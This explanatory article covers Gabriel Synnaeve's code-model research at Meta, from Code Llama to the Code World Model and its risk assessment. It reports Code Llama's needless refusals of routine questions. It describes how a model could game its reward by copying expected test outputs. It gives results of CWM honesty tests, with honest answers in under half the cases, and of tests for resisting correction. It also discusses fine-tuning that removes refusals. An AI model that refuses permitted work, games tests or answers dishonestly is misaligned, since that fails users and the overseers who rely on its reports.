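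Some of the specialists doubted that this added much danger. One said that malicious code was already easy to find online and that writing it was not usually the main obstacle for attackers. Another saw some risk that unskilled attackers would use a model to improve a script step by step. These were opinions about the models of 2023, and Meta did not test whether people with access to Code Llama could do more harm than people without it.

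The researchers also gave the testers' requests for malicious code to both Code Llama and ChatGPT, and used a Llama 2 safety-rating model to score the answers. Code Llama's answers tended to score safer, but the scoring may have favoured Code Llama because its training data included answers that a Llama 2 rating model had selected. The testers also found a few needless refusals. The model could refuse to answer "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", a routine question about stopping a program, but answer a reworded version. Meta also released the base models, which had not had this safety training.

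### Predicting several tokens at once

Code Llama learned by predicting the next token, like other LLMs. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, asked whether a model would learn more from the same text by predicting several future tokens at each position. Synnaeve is the last of five authors. The main body of the network processes the text so far, and *n* separate output layers, or heads, each predict one of the next *n* tokens. Training reduces

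$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

With *n* = 1 this is the usual loss. Each added head replaced one layer of the main body, so the models compared had the same number of parameters. The table gives pass@1 for models trained from scratch on code.

| Parameters | MBPP, one token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, one token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
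| 0.3 billion | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9% | 26.0% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 13 billion | 26.0% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

The method hurt the smallest models and helped those with about 1.3 billion parameters or more. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overlooked it because it fails in small experiments. More training reduced the benefit. After training on a trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model still gained 2.4 points on MBPP but nothing on HumanEval at the first attempt. On multiple-choice tests of ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the model slightly worse. When the researchers trained the finished Llama 2 further on code, predicting four tokens brought no significant gain over predicting one.

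The extra heads also speed up a finished model. They predict the next few tokens, and the main head checks those predictions together instead of producing each token separately. On code, the main head accepted an average of 2.5 of every three predictions, and the model ran three times as fast.

The paper offers a tentative explanation for the better scores. Some tokens commit a program to one approach, and the tokens that follow are easy to predict once that choice is clear. From any position before the choice, those later tokens are hard to predict too, so their losses also push the model to get the choice right. The researchers calculate that such a choice has a weight of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in the loss and an ordinary token a weight of *n*. When the model predicts four tokens at once, these weights are ten and four. Researchers are still developing the method, for instance in *LightMTP* (2026).

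### Can a model predict what code does?

HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write a short function, which it may do by recalling similar ones. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can work out what a given function does. Alex Gu did most of the work as an intern at Meta. Synnaeve is fifth of six authors, and Sida Wang, a Meta researcher, is last.

The benchmark has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Code Llama generated the candidates, and the researchers filtered out any that needed difficult arithmetic or much memory. A model must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. One function removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end. Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx", but the correct output is "xxxxaa", because the string still ends in "e" when the function tries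 to remove the "a"s.

When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 predicted 81% of outputs and 75% of inputs correctly, while the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama managed 46% and 50%. WizardCoder, which other developers made by fine-tuning Code Llama, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with Code Llama's 53.7%, but was not significantly better on CRUXEval. Newer open models soon improved on Code Llama's results. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of about 56% on both tasks. Others have extended the benchmark to 19 more programming languages, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

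### Learning to use test results

When a programmer's code fails, they read the error message and try again. LLMs of 2024 could do this too, but it rarely helped. GPT-4o, for example, solved slightly more competition problems with three independent attempts (25.3%) than with three attempts that each built on the last one's test results (24.3%). In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach models to respond to execution feedback, meaning the errors and test results they get from running their code. Synnaeve, who had worked with Gehring on the StarCraft defogger, is the last of the seven authors.

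The model receives a problem and writes a program, which a computer runs on a few public tests. If any test fails, the model gets the details and tries again, up to three times in all. Once a program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, the computer also runs hidden tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model according to the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final program passes all tests}\\-1 & \text{if the final program fails any test}\\-0.2 & \text{for a reply without valid code}\end{cases}$$

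A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version. The feedback reveals the expected outputs of the public tests, so without hidden tests a model could earn the reward by copying those outputs into its next program.

In one example, the task is to find the largest remainder from dividing one whole number by another, with both between given limits *l* and *r*. The trained model's first program gave 13 for the limits 8 and 26, and the feedback showed that the answer should be 12. Its second program divided *r* by every allowed number in turn. The limits can be as high as a billion, so this took too long, and the feedback reported a timeout. The third program calculated the best divisor directly, as the first whole number above half of *r*, or *l* if that is larger. For the limits 8 and 26, the divisor is 14, which leaves 12. This program passed the public and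 hidden tests.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of problems from programming competitions. The next table compares RLEF with other training methods by the share of the 165 test problems the models solved in up to three attempts.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 3.1 | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Imitating successful series of attempts | 10.0% | 27.2% |
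| RL with one attempt per problem | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| RLEF | 16.0% | 40.1% |

The previous best system, AlphaCodium with GPT-4, had solved 29% by choosing five solutions from 100 samples. With 100 samples and ten final answers, RLEF raised the score of the researchers' own 70-billion-parameter model only from 50.3% to 54.5%. They took this as a sign that RL makes a model's answers less varied, which matters more when the model has many tries.

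Two further experiments tested whether the model used the feedback. The smaller model scored 10.9% when trained without the test results, compared with 16.0% for full RLEF. The researchers also gave fully trained models feedback from unrelated problems. These models repaired far fewer errors, but they still reached some correct answers by trying varied programs. The gain therefore comes partly from better first attempts and more varied retries, and partly from using the feedback.

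Some of the skill carried over to simpler problems outside the training set. The larger model's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. A training run for that model took about 20 hours on 2,304 graphics processors.

RLEF needs tests, which many programs lack, and Gehring and colleagues applied it only to single, self-contained programs. A 2025 paper by Kush Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière introduces TestGenEval, a benchmark of how well models write tests for real software.

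### SWE-RL: learning from past fixes

Real software projects are harder to run than competition programs, because each may need its own environment and tests can be slow. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided running code during training. Synnaeve is seventh of nine authors and Sida Wang is last. The researchers collected records of past changes from the code-hosting site GitHub and selected bug reports for which a developer's fix was available. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model is given the report and the relevant files, and generates reasoning and a patch, or set of edits. The reward is −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the text of the patch matches the developer's.

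This signal takes little compute and gives partial credit. A reward that counted only exact matches stayed close to zero throughout training because there are many ways to write a fix. But textual similarity is an imperfect measure of correctness. A correct patch that looks different from the developer's gets a low score, while one that differs by a single wrong character can get a nearly perfect score. RLEF gives the full reward to any program that passes the tests, but someone must supply the tests and a way to run them.

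The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that a model must fix so that the project's tests pass. This was the best result for a model under 100 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, scored 49.2%, and one system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.0%. The 41.0% result depended on running code after training. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and a program ranked them partly by running tests the model had also written. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%.

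In a simpler comparison, the researchers showed each model the files that needed changing and allowed one patch. The RL model fixed 34.8% of issues, against 29.6% for a model trained on worked examples from the same data. The RL model also improved on tasks outside its training. Its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but the model trained on worked examples reached 75.1%, so that gain was not specific to RL.

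Later models have beaten all these scores. By February 2025, Wei and colleagues already described HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for the tests to separate them. They planned to let the model in their own method run code in a project and learn from the results. Later in 2025, Meta released CWM, a model that Synnaeve and his colleagues trained to predict what code does when it runs.

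## The Code World Model, its risk assessment and his position since 2025

Code World Model (CWM) is an LLM with 32 billion parameters. Meta released it on September 24, 2025, and Synnaeve announced it on X the same day. The CodeGen team at FAIR describes the model in *CWM* (2025), which lists Jade Copet as first author and Synnaeve as last. Synnaeve is also one of three senior core contributors, along with Taco Cohen and Yossi Adi. Jacob Kahn, another core contributor, helped lead the work, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Jacob Kahn*.

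The weights are open, but the licence allows only noncommercial research, whereas Code Llama's allowed commercial use. Users must also share their contact details to get the weights from Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)* page on the hosting site Hugging Face.

A world model predicts how an environment changes after an action. In 2018 Synnaeve and his colleagues proposed such a model for StarCraft, so that a program could test a strategy before playing it. CWM's environments are the Python interpreter, which runs Python programs, and containers, which are isolated copies of a software project with everything it needs to run.

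### A program as a trace

The CWM team wanted the model to learn what each line of code does to a program's variables, and not only which text comes next. The following invented program has three lines:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 2
    return y * 3
```

Running it with *x* = 4 produces this execution trace:

| Event | New values | Line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Call | x = 4 | `def f(x):` |
| Line | none | `y = x + 2` |
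| Line | y = 6 | `return y * 3` |
| Return | result = 18 | `return y * 3` |

For the call and the two line events, the trace shows the state of the variables just before a line runs, then the line itself. The last row adds the result. CWM's format marks unchanged variables with an ellipsis and leaves out global variables and outside effects such as writing a file. During training, the model gets the program and a starting point and learns to predict the rest of the trace. To predict "y = 6", it has to compute 4 + 2, and in a program with branches it also has to determine which line runs next.

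The team traced more than 120 million Python functions collected online. They got inputs for these functions from an older Llama model and from fuzzing, which automatically generates many test inputs. They added about 70,000 traces of solutions to competition problems, and traced the unit tests of more than 21,000 runnable copies of real projects. They used an Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite traces as step-by-step explanations in English. After discarding explanations that ended in the wrong output, they kept 75 million explanations of functions.

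The second dataset contains 3 million records of an LLM agent working on software projects, where it could read and edit files and run commands. In 55% of the records, the agent tried to fix a real issue from GitHub. In the rest, it tried to repair a bug that the researchers had planted, for example by swapping two variables or removing a return statement. The researchers first checked that each planted bug made the project's tests fail. They also kept the agent's failures, because a failed command still shows how a computer responds. CWM learned to predict both the agent's actions and many of the computer's outputs.

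Both datasets were added during mid-training, a 5-trillion-token stage that followed training on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. Together with related material, they made up 30% of the mid-training data.

### What each dataset contributed

To measure the effect of the data, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The table gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified and on CRUXEval, the code prediction benchmark Synnaeve had helped write. The pull requests are records of changes that developers proposed on GitHub, similar to the data used for SWE-RL.

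| Special data in mid-training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but did not raise the score for fixing real software. Training on agent records raised the software-fixing score by 3.7 points, or about 18 of the 500 issues. Each dataset therefore helped most on the task it resembled. This is weak support for the team's hope that learning how code executes will help a model write better code. However, the small models were not trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that world models should improve that stage too, because a model that has already learned how its environment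 behaves can focus on learning which actions earn rewards.

On CRUXEval functions, about 97% of the program states that the full-size model predicts match the real ones exactly. When it writes out a complete trace, it gets the right output 87.7% of the time. Reasoning in English raises that to 94.3% but takes an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace. Before reinforcement learning, traces were more accurate than English, at 87.3% compared with 83.3%.

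The team also tested whether CWM could predict if a program would ever stop running, using 230 programs, half of which never stop. No finite trace can show that a program runs forever, so the model has to generalise. CWM reached 94% with reasoning, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. The researchers caution that the programs were small and that real software has far fewer endless loops.

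In an early demonstration, CWM reasoned about a function in English and then checked its answer by predicting an execution trace. Synnaeve and his colleagues want to build a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead in a program or find inputs that lead to a chosen state.

### Training with a computer's replies

After mid-training, the team trained CWM on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming competitions and software repair. For software repair, the model could work through up to 128 rounds of commands and replies before submitting a patch. The reward combines the tests used in RLEF with the textual similarity used in SWE-RL:

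$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if all hidden tests pass}\\0 & \text{if a test fails but similarity to the developer's patch exceeds 0.5}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A patch that only looks right can no longer earn the full reward, as it could in SWE-RL. But a nearly correct patch still scores higher than one in the wrong place, so the model can learn from issues it cannot yet solve.

Early versions could hardly fix anything because they kept making format errors in long sessions. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, selected its best sessions, and used them as examples to train a fresh copy of the mid-trained model. As they repeated this process, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues the model solved after training on these examples alone rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

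Such sessions vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves expensive processors idle. CWM's training is therefore asynchronous. One group of processors, the workers, continually generates attempts, while another, the trainers, updates the model. The trainers periodically send out new weights, and a worker can switch to them partway through a reply, so one attempt may come from several versions of the model. To limit the mismatch, the system discards attempts whose latest tokens come from a version more than 100 training steps old. The team cites four of its earlier papers that used this approach, including RLEF and a 2019 paper with Synnaeve as first author. The last stage of training used up to 4,608 graphics processors.

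### One attempt or sixteen

Meta's headline result for CWM was 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the model wrote 16 patches and 40 new tests. A program discarded the tests that did not reproduce the bug and kept the patches that passed the most of the project's existing tests. It then ran these patches on the best new tests and submitted the one that passed most often. The result is fair because this method does not use the benchmark's hidden tests, but the method takes many times the computing power of a single attempt.

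| Setup | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Team's tools, best of 16 patches | 65.8% |
| Team's tools, most common patch | 58.4% |
| Team's tools, one attempt | 53.9% |
| Team's setup, command line only | 42.1% |
| OpenHands, 40 to 500 rounds | 36.0% to 42.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 37.6% |

CWM scored 11 to 18 points lower with OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent, other developers' software for running coding agents, even after the team had adapted the software's instructions to the model. It scored about 12 points lower in the team's own setup when it had only a command line, without the editing tools it had trained with. Some of its skill therefore depended on familiar tools, and 53.9% is probably too high an estimate of its performance with different software.

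Choosing among patches also remained difficult. When the model wrote 40 patches per issue, at least one was correct for 80.4% of the issues. Still, CWM scored well above the 41.0% that SWE-RL had reached earlier that year with a larger model.

### The preparedness assessment

Meta cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, because anyone who has the weights can keep and change them. Before the release, Meta's preparedness and AI security teams tested whether CWM could contribute to catastrophic harm. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) presented the results on the day of the release. Synnaeve is not an author of the report, but Kahn is, so the assessors were not entirely separate from the people who built the model.

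They compared CWM with three open models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These are the main results in the May 2026 version of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026):

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved of 40 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Hack The Box, machines compromised of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
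| Hack The Box, average steps completed | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| Meta's exploit tasks, solved of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 23.8% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Cybench consists of challenges from professional hacking competitions. Hack The Box provides practice machines for people to break into. The assessors told the models which kinds of weakness to look for on these machines, and if a model failed a step, it received the correct result and went on to the next one. Even so, no model took over a machine. In all three hacking tests, the models had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge.

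On virology, CWM scored about the same as the human expert baseline of 22%, but below the other models. The assessors concluded that its release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing cyber, chemical or biological risks. They rated CWM "moderate" under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk.

The assessors also tested honesty with 1,000 scenarios that press a model to contradict what it knows. CWM's final answers were honest in 44.8% of the cases where the assessors could establish what it knew, close to Llama and Qwen but far below gpt-oss-120b's 87.3%. This rose to about 57% when they instructed CWM to state what it knew and discuss any conflict before answering. They also tested whether CWM resists correction or seeks power. They reported no concerning findings but withheld the results because they considered the research too immature to interpret.

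### From "no stronger" to "safe to release"

Meta argued mainly that releasing CWM would give little to an attacker who could already download a model at least as capable. The scores fit this argument, since on every test in the table at least one of the three other models did at least as well as CWM. But CWM beat two of them at finding errors in lab protocols, so the argument depends on the strongest open model for each task, not on CWM being weak in general.

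The assessors tested CWM as released, without malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to remove a model's refusals or add harmful skills. They assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing LLMs. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that this assumption fails for open weights because a single expert can alter the model and publish the new version for everyone else. The assessors do not answer this objection, but they call fine-tuning a valuable direction and plan to include it in later assessments.

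The objection is right about the assumption, but it is harder to judge how much the assumption affected the result. Removing refusals would probably have changed little, because CWM refused 0.12% of the questions in one multiple-choice test on hacking knowledge and none in the other 12 multiple-choice tests. A more serious gap is that the assessment did not cover training CWM in new harmful skills. Stein-Perlman allowed that this might not matter, because attackers can do the same to existing open models. That holds only if CWM is no better a starting point than those models, which the assessment did not test. Attackers could also use the versions of CWM from before reinforcement learning, which Meta released so that researchers could train them in new ways.

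A comparison with existing models also cannot show that the existing models are safe. Each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer could keep passing the test even as open models grew more dangerous. In 2025 Meta could also point to low absolute scores, such as the ten Hack The Box machines that no model broke into. But the models had only two basic tools, and none of the tests reproduced a company network with active defenders, so these scores may understate what a skilled attacker could have achieved with the models.

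The assessors took the low scores as a sign of the limits of the frontier models of the time, though they had tested only open ones. Open models have since become far better at hacking. This makes CWM less of a concern, because attackers now have stronger models, but it also makes the comparative rule much more permissive. A developer who applied the rule in late 2026 could release a model far more capable of attacks than any the assessors tested.

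### Public statements

In an April 2024 post on X, Synnaeve addressed "defeatists who think there is nothing else but scale". He pointed out that five years passed between the original transformer and FlashAttention, which computes the transformer's central operation much faster, and told researchers to get back to work. The post appears in a third-party copy of his profile, which contains 14 of his more than 9,000 posts. He was not dismissing scale, and CWM combined new kinds of data with 13 trillion tokens of training before the final stages.

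When RLEF came out in October 2024, he wrote that "for code generation we can turn compute into training data" and that the method would lead to world models. When he announced CWM a year later, he compared planning to imagining the outcomes of different actions, and said that current LLMs struggled to simulate code in this way. He likened CWM's traces to a neural version of *pdb*, Python's standard debugger, that the model could use while reasoning.

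Six days after the release, he summed up what he knew about reinforcement learning in one post, advising researchers to favour exploration, update the model often and focus on throughput, the number of attempts a system can process. He also wrote that a model can easily learn from another version's successes, but that failures are hard to use. This matters for CWM's asynchronous training, where the version that makes an attempt is often older than the one that learns from it.

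None of the 14 posts discusses AI risk or argues for or against open release, although several announce open models. The sample is too small to show what he thinks about either.

### His position since 2025

In October 2024 Synnaeve advertised an internship in "my team" at FAIR's Paris office, so he was leading a group there. The latest dated evidence of where he worked is the CWM paper of September 29, 2025, which lists him with Meta's FAIR CodeGen team.

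Meta reorganised its AI research in 2025 under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. AI Engineer describes Kahn as a research manager there who co-leads research on code generation. Work on code therefore continued in the new division, but this does not show whether Synnaeve stayed with it.

Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, has since left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris, according to *From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, France's data protection authority. He and Synnaeve had both worked on MDETR, a 2021 system that finds the objects a text mentions in an image. AMI is also working on world models, but of the physical world instead of computers. The shared interest and city are not evidence that Synnaeve joined him.

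ML Anthology lists one 2026 paper by Synnaeve, *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, which appeared at ICLR. He is the eighth of nine authors, who also include Copet and two other CWM contributors. The listing gives no affiliations, and researchers submit papers to ICLR months before the conference. A 2026 copy of his X profile gives his field as reinforcement learning and code generation and names no employer.
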